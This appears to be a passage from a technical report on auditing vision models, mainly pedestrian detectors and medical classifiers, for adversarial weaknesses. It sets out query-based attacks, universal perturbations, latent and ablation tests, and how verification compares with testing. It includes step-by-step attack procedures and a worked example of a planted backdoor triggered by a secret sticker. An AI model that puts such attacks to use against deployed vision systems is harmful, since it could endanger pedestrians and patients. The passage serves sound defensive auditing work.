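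A typical decision-based attack therefore starts from an image that the model already gets wrong:

1. Take an image that the product labels incorrectly, such as the original with very heavy noise.
2. Blend it with the original, halving the interval each time, until the label is about to change back. Ten queries locate this point to within about a thousandth of the distance.
3. Try small random changes around this point and note which ones keep the wrong label.
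4. Use those answers to choose a direction that leads closer to the original.
5. Repeat until the image lies within the perturbation budget or the queries run out.

When Ilyas and colleagues removed the scores from their classifier's output, their attack's success rate fell only to 90%, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million. At 30 frames a second, that many queries would take 25 hours for a single image.

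Newer methods are designed to use far fewer queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports better results than earlier decision-based attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries. Its method uses the edges of objects in the image to guide the search, because the first few labels give little information about the shape of the decision boundary. Since these attacks start with a wrongly labelled image, success depends on how close to the original the auditor requires the final image to be. An attack that fails after 1,000 queries with a perturbation limit of 8/255 might have succeeded with a limit of 16/255.

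### Why detectors are harder to query

A classifier returns a label or a fixed number of scores for each image, but a detector returns a list of boxes that varies in length and can be empty. The auditor also sees only the boxes that remain after low-confidence boxes and duplicates are removed.

Suppose the network places three overlapping boxes on a pedestrian, with confidences of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.75, and the product shows only the first. If an attack lowers the first box's confidence to 0.30, the product shows the second box instead. The auditor sees the confidence fall only from 0.82 to 0.79 and may conclude that the attack had almost no effect. Liang and colleagues identify this replacement as one of two main obstacles to attacking detectors.

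The other obstacle is that the attack has to suppress every box that could replace the one around the pedestrian. Two corner pixels define a box, so the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels.

The confidence threshold also hides information. If it is 0.4, the list omits boxes scored 0.39 and 0.01 alike. This matters most when an auditor tries to create a false pedestrian, because the auditor can't see that a change has raised a box's score from 0.01 to 0.39. An auditor who receives the boxes and scores before filtering avoids these problems, but then has grey-box access.

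Liang and colleagues measured how much harder detectors are to attack. With about 4,000 queries per image, the gradient estimate that Ilyas and colleagues had used lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 0.51 to 0.49. Square Attack lowered it to 0.28. Liang and colleagues' own attack lowered it to 0.21 by changing several rectangles at once and concentrating on places where the detector had reported objects. They used only 100 images, but the gap between 0.49 and 0.21 is large enough to show that a poorly chosen attack can make a detector look robust.

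#### Trackers

In a car, a tracker usually processes the boxes next. It uses each object's position and speed to predict where the object will be in the next frame, then matches the new boxes to these predictions. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the tracker can keep estimating the person's position until the detector finds them again. It can also ignore a false box that appears only briefly.

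Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested how much this helps in a driving simulator. They attacked the detector over 300 consecutive frames, mostly by creating false boxes. The first frames contained few false boxes, and the tracker was largely unaffected. As the attack continued, trackers that used YOLOv3 fell from 53–56% to 15–17% on a combined score for finding objects and keeping their identities. The results show that a sustained attack can defeat a tracker, but because the attacks used gradients, they don't show how many queries a black-box attack would need.

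The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a white-box attack called Tracker Hijacking, which alters only a few frames but causes lasting tracking failures.

An auditor who can observe only the tracker's output has to use a video clip for each query and clear the tracker's memory before the next one. If each clip lasts one second and runs in real time, 10,000 queries take about 2.8 hours per scene instead of 5.6 minutes.

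### Recent results on detectors

Recent attacks need far fewer queries than the 10,000 in the calculation above. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) tested several of them on YOLOv11, using photographs in which the detector had found exactly one object. Sparse-RS, which changes a few pixels drastically, removed the detector's bounding box in 76.9% of images. Square Attack, which could change the whole image but only slightly, removed it in 27.7%.

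In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) searched for a patch's position, pattern and size together. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector's confidence in the main object class fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower.

| Attack | Detector | Goal | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
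| Sparse-RS (Navaratnarajah and colleagues) | YOLOv11 | Remove the box | 76.9% | 432 (average) |
| Square Attack (Navaratnarajah and colleagues) | YOLOv11 | Remove the box | 27.7% | 274 (average) |
| Sparse-RS (Navaratnarajah and colleagues) | YOLOv11 | Add a false box | 88.2% | 104 (average) |
| Square Attack (Navaratnarajah and colleagues) | YOLOv11 | Add a false box | 79.2% | 107 (average) |
| Adaptive patch (MohajerAnsari and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | Suppress the main class | 89.7% | 177 or 8 (median) |
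| Adaptive patch (MohajerAnsari and colleagues) | YOLOv5 | Suppress the main class | 77.5% | 1,079 or 49 (median) |
| Adaptive patch (MohajerAnsari and colleagues) | YOLOS | Suppress the main class | 59.1% | 290 (median) |

For two of the detectors, the paper gives different median query counts for the patch attack in different places and doesn't explain why. The success rates are the same in both places. An auditor planning a test should assume the higher counts.

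The averages for YOLOv11 also understate how many queries an audit needs, because they seem to include only successful attacks. Square Attack failed to remove the box in 72.3% of images, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues allowed up to 3,500 iterations. If every failed attempt used all 3,500, at one query each, the average over all images would be about 2,600 queries for Square Attack and about 1,140 for Sparse-RS.

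Creating a false box took fewer queries than removing a real one, even though the detector hides low-confidence boxes. This is probably because a false box can appear anywhere in the image, while a removal has to suppress one particular object. Changing an object's label was much harder, and neither Sparse-RS nor Square Attack succeeded in more than 6% of images.

A patch can also cause a failure simply by hiding the object. The median patch on YOLOv5 covered 8.3% of the image, and the search could place it over the object. If a patch hides most of a bicycle, a person might miss the bicycle too. An auditor can check for this by putting a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place. Only the additional failures with the optimised pattern, beyond those with the grey patch, are evidence of an adversarial weakness.

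Navaratnarajah and colleagues also developed attacks that need only the label and the position of the box. The attacks first cover parts of the image to find a small set of pixels that is enough for the detection, then add noise to those pixels. This removed the box in 28% to 33% of images when the visible change was limited. Finding the pixels takes about 2,125 queries per image, though the auditor can reuse the pixels for other attacks. In 62% of cases, some of the pixels lay outside the object's box, so an auditor who alters only the pedestrian may miss failures caused by the background.

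Small samples make it hard to rank detectors by how often an attack fools them. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), which hides camouflage in 3D models of scenes, disguised a stop sign as a clock and fooled YOLOv11 in 72 of 114 views, or 63%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 72%. The rate for DETR, another detector, was 54%, with an interval from 45% to 62%, so the two may be equally vulnerable.

### What a clean result means

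Suppose an auditor tests a detector on n randomly chosen scenes and it makes no errors. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 scenes without a failure, the auditor can say the failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 1,000, probably below 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean missing three of every 1,000 pedestrians. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 30 million driving hours without a death, since 3 divided by 30 million is one in ten million.

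The bound applies only if the scenes are independent and come from the conditions the claim covers. Three thousand frames from ten drives are not 3,000 independent trials. If the auditor counts each drive as one trial, ten drives without a failure only show that fewer than about 26% of such drives would contain one. If all the drives were in summer, the result doesn't bound the failure rate in snow.

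The rule doesn't protect against attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random. In Navaratnarajah and colleagues' tests, random noise over the whole image removed YOLOv11's bounding box in only 0.29% of images. Noise aimed at the important pixels, under the same limit on visible change, removed it in up to 33%. An auditor who tried only random noise would have measured that failure rate correctly but missed the weakness to targeted noise.

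The auditor also can't count the queries of a search as independent trials. If a score-based attack makes 10,000 queries on one image without success, the auditor can't conclude that the failure rate is below 3/10,000, because each query depends on the earlier ones and all of them concern the same image.

An auditor can estimate how often an attack succeeds by testing it on randomly chosen images. If a fixed attack with 10,000 queries per image fails on all of 1,000 such images, it would probably succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar images. The test takes about 93 hours, and the bound holds only for that attack and number of queries, so a stronger attack could succeed more often.

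## What can an auditor learn by attacking a network's internal units?

An auditor who can only submit images and read the output learns very little until the output changes. With white-box access, the auditor can also observe and alter the network's internal units, the neurons and channels that process the image. This can reveal weaknesses that a search over images hasn't found, though some of them may be impossible to trigger with a real image.

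Researchers use the words "feature", "latent" and "internal" for several techniques, which need different access and prove different things:

| Technique | What the auditor does | What it needs | What a failure proves | What a clean result proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attack | Changes the image to shift the activations of a chosen layer | Weights of the audited model or a surrogate | The product errs on this image, if its output is wrong too | Only that this search failed |
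| Latent perturbation | Changes the activations and leaves the image alone | Weights and activations | The later layers can fail, though perhaps not with any real image | The later layers withstood the changes tried |
| Unit ablation | Switches units off | Weights and activations | The output depends on these units | Little, because other units may do the same job |
| Feature synthesis and trigger search | Builds an image that excites a unit, or a pattern that causes the same error in many images | Weights | The unit responds to this image, or the pattern causes the error | Only that this search failed |
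| Formal verification | Calculates limits on the output for all inputs within a budget | Weights | The product errs on a specific input | No input within the budget causes the stated error |

None of the vehicle or medical rules described so far requires these tests, and the results below come from academic research.

### Shifting the features with a changed image

The PGD attack in the German pilot changed the image to make the network's final answer worse. A feature-level attack changes the image to alter the activations of a layer inside the network. If f_l(x) is the activations of layer l on image x, the auditor looks for a change δ, within the perturbation budget, that moves f_l(x + δ) as far as possible from f_l(x). The auditor can also move the activations towards those of another image, such as the same street without the pedestrian.

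A common measure of the shift is the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, used this measure to attack seven networks that turn microscope images of tissue into features. Developers train such a foundation model once on a very large collection of images, and others build diagnostic software on top of it. The attack looked for a single noise pattern that would disrupt the features of any image:

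1. Add the pattern to an image and run the original and the altered image through a model called UNI2-h.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the two sets of features.
3. Adjust the pattern to reduce the similarity, keeping the change to each pixel value within 20 of 255 levels.
4. Go through 900 images in this way ten times, which took about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

Wang and colleagues then added the finished pattern to new images, and a simple classifier used the features to sort them into nine tissue types. With UNI2-h, accuracy fell to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common types. The same pattern also reduced accuracy with models that weren't used to design it, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on any of the models, so the pattern's structure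 caused the drops.

The perturbation limit was two and a half times the common 8/255, although Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. They tested only small patches of tissue. They expect software that assesses whole slides to be vulnerable too, but haven't shown this.

It is less clear that targeting the features made the attack stronger. Wang and colleagues also attacked the classifier's answer, computing a separate pattern for each image. Accuracy on those images fell from 97.37% to zero, but it stayed at 95.00% on other images. The feature-level pattern did work on new images, but that may be because it had to fit 900 images instead of one. When they attacked the classifier's answer with one pattern per tissue type, accuracy on new images of that type fell to 29.80%, so patterns that target the output can work on new images too.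 An auditor who has the finished product's weights should still attack its output first.

Feature-level attacks are more useful when the auditor doesn't know which products will use the features. For example, a supplier may sell the same backbone, the part of a network that extracts features, to several carmakers. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack for this situation and notes that measuring it with cosine similarity can mislead, because some models' features aren't centred on zero. The features (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a similarity of 0.995, although they may belong to quite different objects. If the average over many images is (10, 10), subtracting it leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose similarity is 0.

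*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents an attack on both a model's features and its attention mechanism, which controls how strongly different parts of an image influence each other. The attack disrupted a variety of tasks, so an auditor who tests a shared backbone could warn several manufacturers at once.

Even a large shift in the features doesn't prove that a product fails. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4) and the rest of the network uses only the first number. An attack that changes the features to (3, −4) lowers their cosine similarity to the original from 1 to −0.28, but the network's output stays the same. The auditor therefore has to count errors in the output, and can use the feature shift to help explain them.

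Some attacks have "latent" in their name but don't attack the audited network's internal units. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to encode an image as a compact list of numbers. It changes these numbers to fool a surrogate classifier, with a soft limit on how much each pixel changes, and decodes them into a new image. An auditor with only black-box access to a product can test it on this image.

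### Changing the units directly

In a latent perturbation, the auditor keeps the image the same and changes the activations from h to h + η. The size of this change has its own limit, ‖η‖ ≤ ρ. The later layers then process activations that perhaps no image could produce.

A toy detector shows the problem. Its input x is a single number between −2 and 2, and it has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), score = 3 − h₁ − h₂

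Consider a detector with one input, x, and two internal units, h₁ and h₂, that reports a pedestrian when its score is positive. One of the two units is always 0, so the score never falls below 1 and the detector finds the pedestrian for every input. At x = 2, the units are (2, 0) and the score is 1. If the auditor adds 1.5 to h₂, the score becomes −0.5 and the detector misses the pedestrian. But no input can cause this failure, because h₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and h₂ is 1.5 only when x is −1.5.

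Adding 1.5 to h₁ instead also gives a score of −0.5, but the altered units now have the values that a possible input, x = 3.5, would produce. That input lies outside the stated range, so the detector still meets its specification. If the manufacturer later fits a camera that produces larger values, this failure could occur in use.

The argument for latent tests is that they can expose failures that no input search has yet found. Suppose a malicious developer plants a third unit in the toy detector:

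h₃ = max(0, s − 0.9), score = 3 − h₁ − h₂ − 40h₃

Here s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a sticker in the image matches a secret pattern. On ordinary images, s stays well below 0.9, h₃ is 0 and the detector works perfectly. With a perfect match, h₃ is 0.1, which lowers the score by 4, and the detector misses every pedestrian. PGD can't find this failure from an ordinary image, because raising s slightly leaves h₃ at 0 and the gradient through h₃ is 0. A latent perturbation finds it easily, since adding 0.03 to h₃ at x = 2 lowers the score to −0.2.

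Casper and colleagues argue that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, can be easier to find in a network's activations than in its input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also describes perturbing activations as a way to uncover weaknesses without an example of the input that triggers them. That paper is about language models, so it doesn't show how often the method finds backdoors in detectors.

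Latent tests also need less computation. If the auditor perturbs layer 40 of a 50-layer network, each step of the search only has to run the last ten layers. This saves about 80% of the computation if all layers take equally long.

But the latent test alone can't distinguish the impossible failure in h₂ from the planted one in h₃. The auditor has to use a feature-level attack, with h + η as its target, to search for an image that produces the altered activations. Finding one within the input budget shows that the failure is real, but failing to find one doesn't prove that no such image exists.

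Real systems can also make internal states hard to reach. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) examines systems that fit parameters to an image and then classify those parameters instead of the pixels. According to the paper, these systems are robust because an attacker can't alter the parameters directly, so any change to the image has to survive the fitting. The disturbance shrank sharply when it entered the classifier's first layer. A latent test that altered the parameters would bypass the fitting and make the system look weaker than it is.

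An auditor should test that explanation further before accepting it, though. A gradient-based attacker has to calculate gradients through the whole fitting procedure, which may make them uninformative. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the system look more robust than it is. A black-box search, which doesn't use gradients, would be a useful check.

Another difficulty is that the limit ρ has no fixed physical meaning. Suppose the developer of the two-unit toy detector multiplies both units by 10 and divides them by 10 when calculating the score. The detector still gives the same score for every input. But adding 1.5 to h₂ at x = 2 now lowers the score only from 1 to 0.85, and the detector passes the test it failed earlier. A manufacturer could therefore improve its result without making the product safer. To prevent this, the auditor can set ρ relative to how much each unit varies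 on ordinary images.

Casper and colleagues also argue that latent tests can provide stronger assurance, and they cite several vision studies in which robustness to latent attacks indicated robustness to input attacks. Latent robustness guarantees input robustness only if the latent limit covers every activation change that an allowed input can cause. In the two-unit toy detector, changing x by up to 0.5 moves the activations by at most 0.5. At x = 1, every latent change of that size (measured by L2) leaves a score of at least 1.29, so no allowed input change can hide the pedestrian. In a real network, the auditor would first have to prove how far the activations can move, which is a task for formal verification.

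### Switching units off and searching for triggers

Auditors can use ablation, which means switching off units in a network, to find out whether the network relies on a shortcut instead of signs of disease. Suppose a unit in a nodule detector responds to a text label that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of each image. The detector finds 94% of nodules at that hospital and 78% elsewhere. If the auditor switches the unit off and the detector then finds 80% of nodules at that hospital and still finds 78% elsewhere, it was probably using the label.

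The auditor should then blank out the label in the images and test the unaltered network, because switching off a unit, like a latent perturbation, can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Setting the unit to its average value usually disturbs the network less than setting it to zero. If ablation has no effect, the shortcut may still exist, since another unit may respond to the same label. In the toy detector, switching off the planted unit h₃ changes nothing on ordinary images, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would think the unit harmless.

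To find out what a unit responds to, the auditor can synthesise an image that strongly activates it. Starting from a grey or random image, the auditor calculates how each pixel affects the unit and changes the pixels in small steps to increase its activation. For the planted unit, the auditor has to increase s − 0.9, the value before the network replaces negative numbers with 0, because h₃ stays at 0 while s is below 0.9 and small pixel changes don't affect it. The finished image might contain the secret sticker. In real networks, such images often show odd textures, which someone has to interpret. In 2022, Berghoff and colleagues listed interpreting networks among the areas of auditing that needed the most work.

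A trigger search looks for one small pattern that causes the same error in many images. Guessing is unlikely to succeed because a sticker with a 4-by-4 grid of black or white squares has 65,536 possible patterns, and the auditor also has to guess its size and position. Gradients can shorten the search if a partly correct sticker has some effect. In the toy detector, such a sticker has no effect until the match exceeds 90%, so the auditor would have to start from the suspicious unit.

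For detectors, the auditor has to look for several kinds of error. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, describes triggers that make the network mislabel an object, miss it, or report a "ghost" object where there is none. An auditor who checked only for wrong labels would overlook a sticker that makes the detector miss pedestrians.

Finding such a pattern doesn't prove that someone planted it. Wang and colleagues' noise pattern disrupted seven pathology models, and nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with them. Sabotage is much more likely if the training data shows the same sticker on dozens of pedestrians whose bounding boxes are missing from the labels than if the sticker never appears. An auditor therefore needs outside-the-box access, which includes the training data, as well as the weights to establish where a trigger came from.

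### Proving that no failure exists

The techniques above can find failures but can't rule them out. Formal verification can rule them out for a precisely stated set of inputs. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) states the usual goal for a classifier, which is that the correct label must score higher than every other label for all inputs near the original.

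The simplest method passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of a single image. In the two-unit toy detector, x lies between −2 and 2, so each unit lies between 0 and 2. The method then gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 as the lowest possible score, so the proof fails even though the detector never misses the pedestrian. This score is too low because the method, like the latent test, allows both units to be 2 at once.

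The auditor can correct this by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x is between 0 and 2, h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 1. If x is between −2 and 0, h₁ is 0 and the score is again at least 1. The detector therefore finds the pedestrian for every x between −2 and 2. The method can take a lot of computing time because each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 20 such units can create more than a million. Good tools calculate tighter limits so they need fewer splits.

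The proof applies only to the inputs the auditor specifies. If the auditor tests the version with the planted unit and lets only x vary, with no sticker in the image, the proof succeeds and the auditor doesn't discover the trigger.

#### How far verification scales

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools handle larger networks. One test uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2. For each image, a tool has to prove that, under every change within the budget, the detector will still report the same object with sufficient confidence in at least one box. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved this in 66 of 72 cases, with an average time limit of five minutes per case. A simple tool that calculates bounds but doesn't split the problem proved it in only 8.

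The detector in this test is much smaller than those in cars. The organisers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used adversarial training. The detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a 640 by 640 image contains about 150 times as many values. The property also allows any number of false boxes, so a detector that made a car brake for objects that weren't there would still pass. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same small detector, so the competition's detector test hasn't grown since last year.

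Researchers who work with larger detectors often have to do without proofs. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on detecting objects in sonar images, says that verifying networks such as YOLOX is infeasible in most cases when computing resources are limited. It uses attacks instead and acknowledges that they provide no guarantee.

The number of weights is only one of the things that can make a network hard to verify. In the 2026 competition, the verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 18 cases for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The permitted changes covered anywhere from a single pixel to the whole image, but Ladner and colleagues don't say how much each pixel could change.

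Much smaller networks for German traffic signs were harder to verify. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36 of 45 cases and couldn't decide the other nine, so it never proved a network robust at any of the five budgets. The networks had correctly classified between 82% and 96% of unaltered German signs. The test covered only three images per network, too few to estimate robust accuracy, but one valid adversarial example is enough to disprove a claim that a network withstands every change within the budget.

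When some proofs don't finish, an auditor can only give a range for a network's robust accuracy. The competition report includes a larger test, in which networks classify 10,000 small photographs into ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 2/255. For one network, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the images would keep their correct label and ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell which network is more robust, even though the tool spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image. The unfinished proofs for the wider network alone took about 400 hours of computing time.

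Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce their accuracy. For a network trained and tested with a budget of 8/255, the tool ran out of time on only 1.3% of images. However, this network classified only 57.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 83.5% for the network trained for 2/255.

#### Can the auditor trust the proof?

A verification tool is sound if it confirms only properties that are true. Bugs and rounding errors can make it unsound. When a tool reports an input that makes the network fail, the auditor can check the result by running that input through the network. A claimed proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require proofs that others can examine.

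In the competition's test on two small vision transformers, networks that use attention to process images, a tool called ACT reported proofs of safety for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but a faulty tool that declared every case safe would probably also have scored 200, because the organisers had removed nearly all images for which they could find an adversarial example. The competition counted ten of ACT's answers on other tests as incorrect. To check a tool, an auditor should include some cases where the network is known to fail, and preferably use a second tool as well.

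Auditors can settle for a probabilistic guarantee when a network is too large to verify. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi and Sasaki, 2025) presents such a method for networks that assign a class to every pixel, and tests it on street scenes and medical images, including lungs. The method uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that measures how the outputs vary across a sample of altered images and derives limits that the outputs for further images of the same kind will rarely exceed.

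As with a black-box test on random scenes, the guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample. A guarantee based on random noise could be correct for an ordinary noisy scanner and still give no protection against an intruder who alters the scans.

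## How much does a black-box audit miss?

A good black-box search finds roughly a third to two fifths as many failures as the standard white-box test in image classifiers hardened by adversarial training. Unhardened classifiers have so many weaknesses that black-box attacks find most of them too. There is less evidence on object detectors, and it is harder to interpret, partly because some researchers used white-box attacks that were too weak.

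### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

*Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) reports a PGD attack on 500 photographs. With white-box access to a detector built on ResNet-50, the attack cut mAP from 33.51% to 0.02%. When transferred to a detector built on MobileNet, it lowered mAP only from 53.74% to 45.03%. Because the second detector may be harder to fool, the difference between these drops can't be taken as the amount a black-box audit misses.

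In a fair comparison, both attacks target the same model version and use the same images, perturbation budget and goal. The goal matters because some errors are much easier to cause than others, as Square Attack's results on YOLOv11 showed.

Computing time is harder to equalise. A gradient step runs the network forwards once and backwards once, which takes about as much computation as two or three queries. Ten white-box steps therefore equal 20 or 30 queries, and a black-box attack that needs 3,000 queries uses at least 100 times as much computation. An auditor can give both attacks the same time, or let each run until it stops improving and report how long that took.

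### Object detectors

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) comes close to these conditions. It tested an attack called EBAD on seven detectors, with 500 photographs, an L∞ budget of 10/255 and at most ten queries per image. It tested the attack on each detector once with that detector as the surrogate, which amounts to white-box access, and six times with a different one.

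In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) offer a rare comparison that includes internal units. They attacked detection transformers, which are detectors built around attention. Their attack changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 to push the network's attention towards a useless pattern, such as one that weights every part of the image equally. It does not use the detector's output. They compared it with AFOG, an output-based attack from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), and also tested images made using one detector on another.

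The table gives the share of each detector's mAP that the attack removed:

| Detector | Attack | Black-box, through a surrogate | White-box | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-MN | EBAD | 4.4% | 43.4% | Up to 10 queries |
| RetinaNet | EBAD | 11.1% | 27.4% | Up to 10 queries |
| Faster R-CNN | EBAD | 10.0% | 17.4% | Up to 10 queries |
| GLIP | EBAD | 4.6% | 14.9% | Up to 10 queries |
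| DETR | EBAD | 7.9% | 8.0% | Up to 10 queries |
| DETR | AFOG (output) | 68.6% | 90.3% | 10 steps |
| DETR | Attention | 70.7% | 97.7% | 10 steps |
| DINO-R50 | AFOG (output) | 63.8% | 89.2% | 10 steps |
| DINO-R50 | Attention | 75.2% | 91.5% | 10 steps |

The EBAD figures for black-box access are averages over six surrogates, while the others come from a single surrogate. The two studies also require different amounts of overlap between predicted and true boxes, so small differences between their figures mean little.

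The difference for DETR is far too large for that to explain. In the EBAD test, DETR looked like the most robust of the seven detectors to white-box attack. Images computed on RetinaNet even did slightly more damage, at 8.8%, than images computed with DETR's own gradients. An auditor should treat such a result as a warning that the white-box attack isn't working properly. AFOG and the attention attack later removed at least 90% of DETR's mAP with a smaller budget, so EBAD had missed most of DETR's vulnerability.

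EBAD was also a weak choice for Faster R-CNN. In another of the survey's tests, on 5,000 photographs, a white-box attack called TOG removed 55.6% of that detector's mAP, while EBAD removed 22.4% with the same budget and number of steps. TOG took about 4 seconds per image, compared with 20 for EBAD. The survey concludes that robustness to white-box attacks and robustness to black-box attacks are not correlated. The correlation across its seven detectors is only about −0.2, but that may reflect EBAD's weakness as much as any property of the detectors.

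Attacking the attention found more failures than attacking the output, but the advantage varied. On DETR, the attention attack, AFOG, cut mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, while the output attack cut it to 4.1. AFOG did only very slightly better on a version of DINO that uses a ConvNeXt network. On the largest detector, which has over a billion weights, AFOG left an mAP of 11.56 and the output attack left 12.2. An auditor with the weights would therefore do well to run both attacks.

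A long black-box search can come fairly close to these results. Jayasundara and colleagues list an attack called GARSDC that reduced DETR's mAP to 6.0 with more than 3,000 iterations and a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, though they took this figure from the AFOG paper and didn't run the attack themselves. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) introduced GARSDC, which starts with changes computed on surrogate models and improves them through queries. The quality of the search can matter as much as the level of access. On another detector, ATSS, GARSDC lowered mAP from 0.54 to 0.04 with an average of 1,837 queries, while Square Attack lowered it only to 0.23 with 3,505.

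In one recent test, a black-box attack appeared to beat two white-box patch attacks. *ColorFD* (2026) hides aircraft in aerial photographs by placing plain coloured patches on them. It made YOLOv5u miss 79.6% of 407 aircraft, while the white-box attacks made it miss 77.6% and 59.0%. But the patches differed in size, and the lead over the better white-box attack is only about eight aircraft. *ColorFD* also searches for the best position for each patch, which may have helped it more than gradients helped the white-box attacks.

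### Classifiers, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers commonly test classifiers with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs several attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists three of its components: APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label; and Square Attack, which is a black-box search. RobustBench, a public ranking that followed in 2021, uses AutoAttack to compare hardened classifiers under fixed limits on how much an image can be altered.

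Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran AutoAttack and 14 black-box attacks on nine models from RobustBench, using photographs from the ImageNet collection and an L∞ budget of 4/255. These are the success rates for four of the models:

| Hardened classifier | AutoAttack (white-box) | Square Attack (scores) | SignFlip (labels only) | Best pure transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
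| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The attacks found fewer failures when the attacker could see less of the model. An auditor who had tested the ResNet-50 only with images from an ordinary surrogate would have found failures on fewer than 3% of images and might have called the model robust. With access to the model's scores, the auditor would have found 37% as many failures as AutoAttack.

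TREMBA, an attack that combines surrogates with queries, fooled an unhardened ResNet-50 on 89.6% of images but the version hardened by adversarial training on only 3.6%. A black-box audit therefore misses the most when the manufacturer has used adversarial training, which the FDA's draft guidance suggests as a defence. The auditor may see the black-box success rate fall sharply and overestimate how much the training helped.

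Doubling the number of queries in a separate test by Djilani and colleagues didn't close the gap. TREMBA's success rate against the hardened ResNet-50 rose from 32.7% to 37.8%, while that of a similar attack, BASES, barely changed. Adding a hardened model to the surrogates helped more, raising BASES's success rate against Swin-L from 1.3% to 12.6%, almost half of AutoAttack's. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, however, hardened surrogates lowered BASES's success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%, so an auditor needs both hardened and ordinary surrogates.

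Models that rank high under white-box attacks don't always rank high under black-box attacks either. The second-ranked model on RobustBench combines a hardened network with an ordinary one, and it resisted several transfer attacks less well than much lower-ranked models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks built on ordinary surrogates exploit its ordinary half. An authority that compared two products by their AutoAttack scores alone could therefore pick the one that is easier to attack without access to the weights.

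Researchers still treat AutoAttack as an important benchmark, but it has limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that it reduces nearly all unhardened classifiers to less than 10% accuracy, which makes it useless for ranking them. The paper used simpler gradient attacks instead and reached mostly the same conclusions. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* adds that testing at a single perturbation budget can mislead, since a model that withstands 4/255 may fail at 8/255.

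AutoAttack at several budgets is a sensible minimum for auditing a classifier. To extend the black-box part of the test, the auditor can use *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a code library of 59 black-box attacks. RobustBench doesn't rank detectors, so an auditor of a car's pedestrian detector has to choose and justify a set of attacks, and the results for DETR show how badly that choice can go wrong.

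### When gradients mislead the auditor

Gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become uninformative, can also make a white-box test too lenient. Djilani and colleagues recount an early example, published in 2017, in which Papernot and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks. Training with small perturbations had masked the networks' gradients, and a black-box attack got past the defence once the attackers doubled the perturbation budget. Training with larger perturbations gave real protection.

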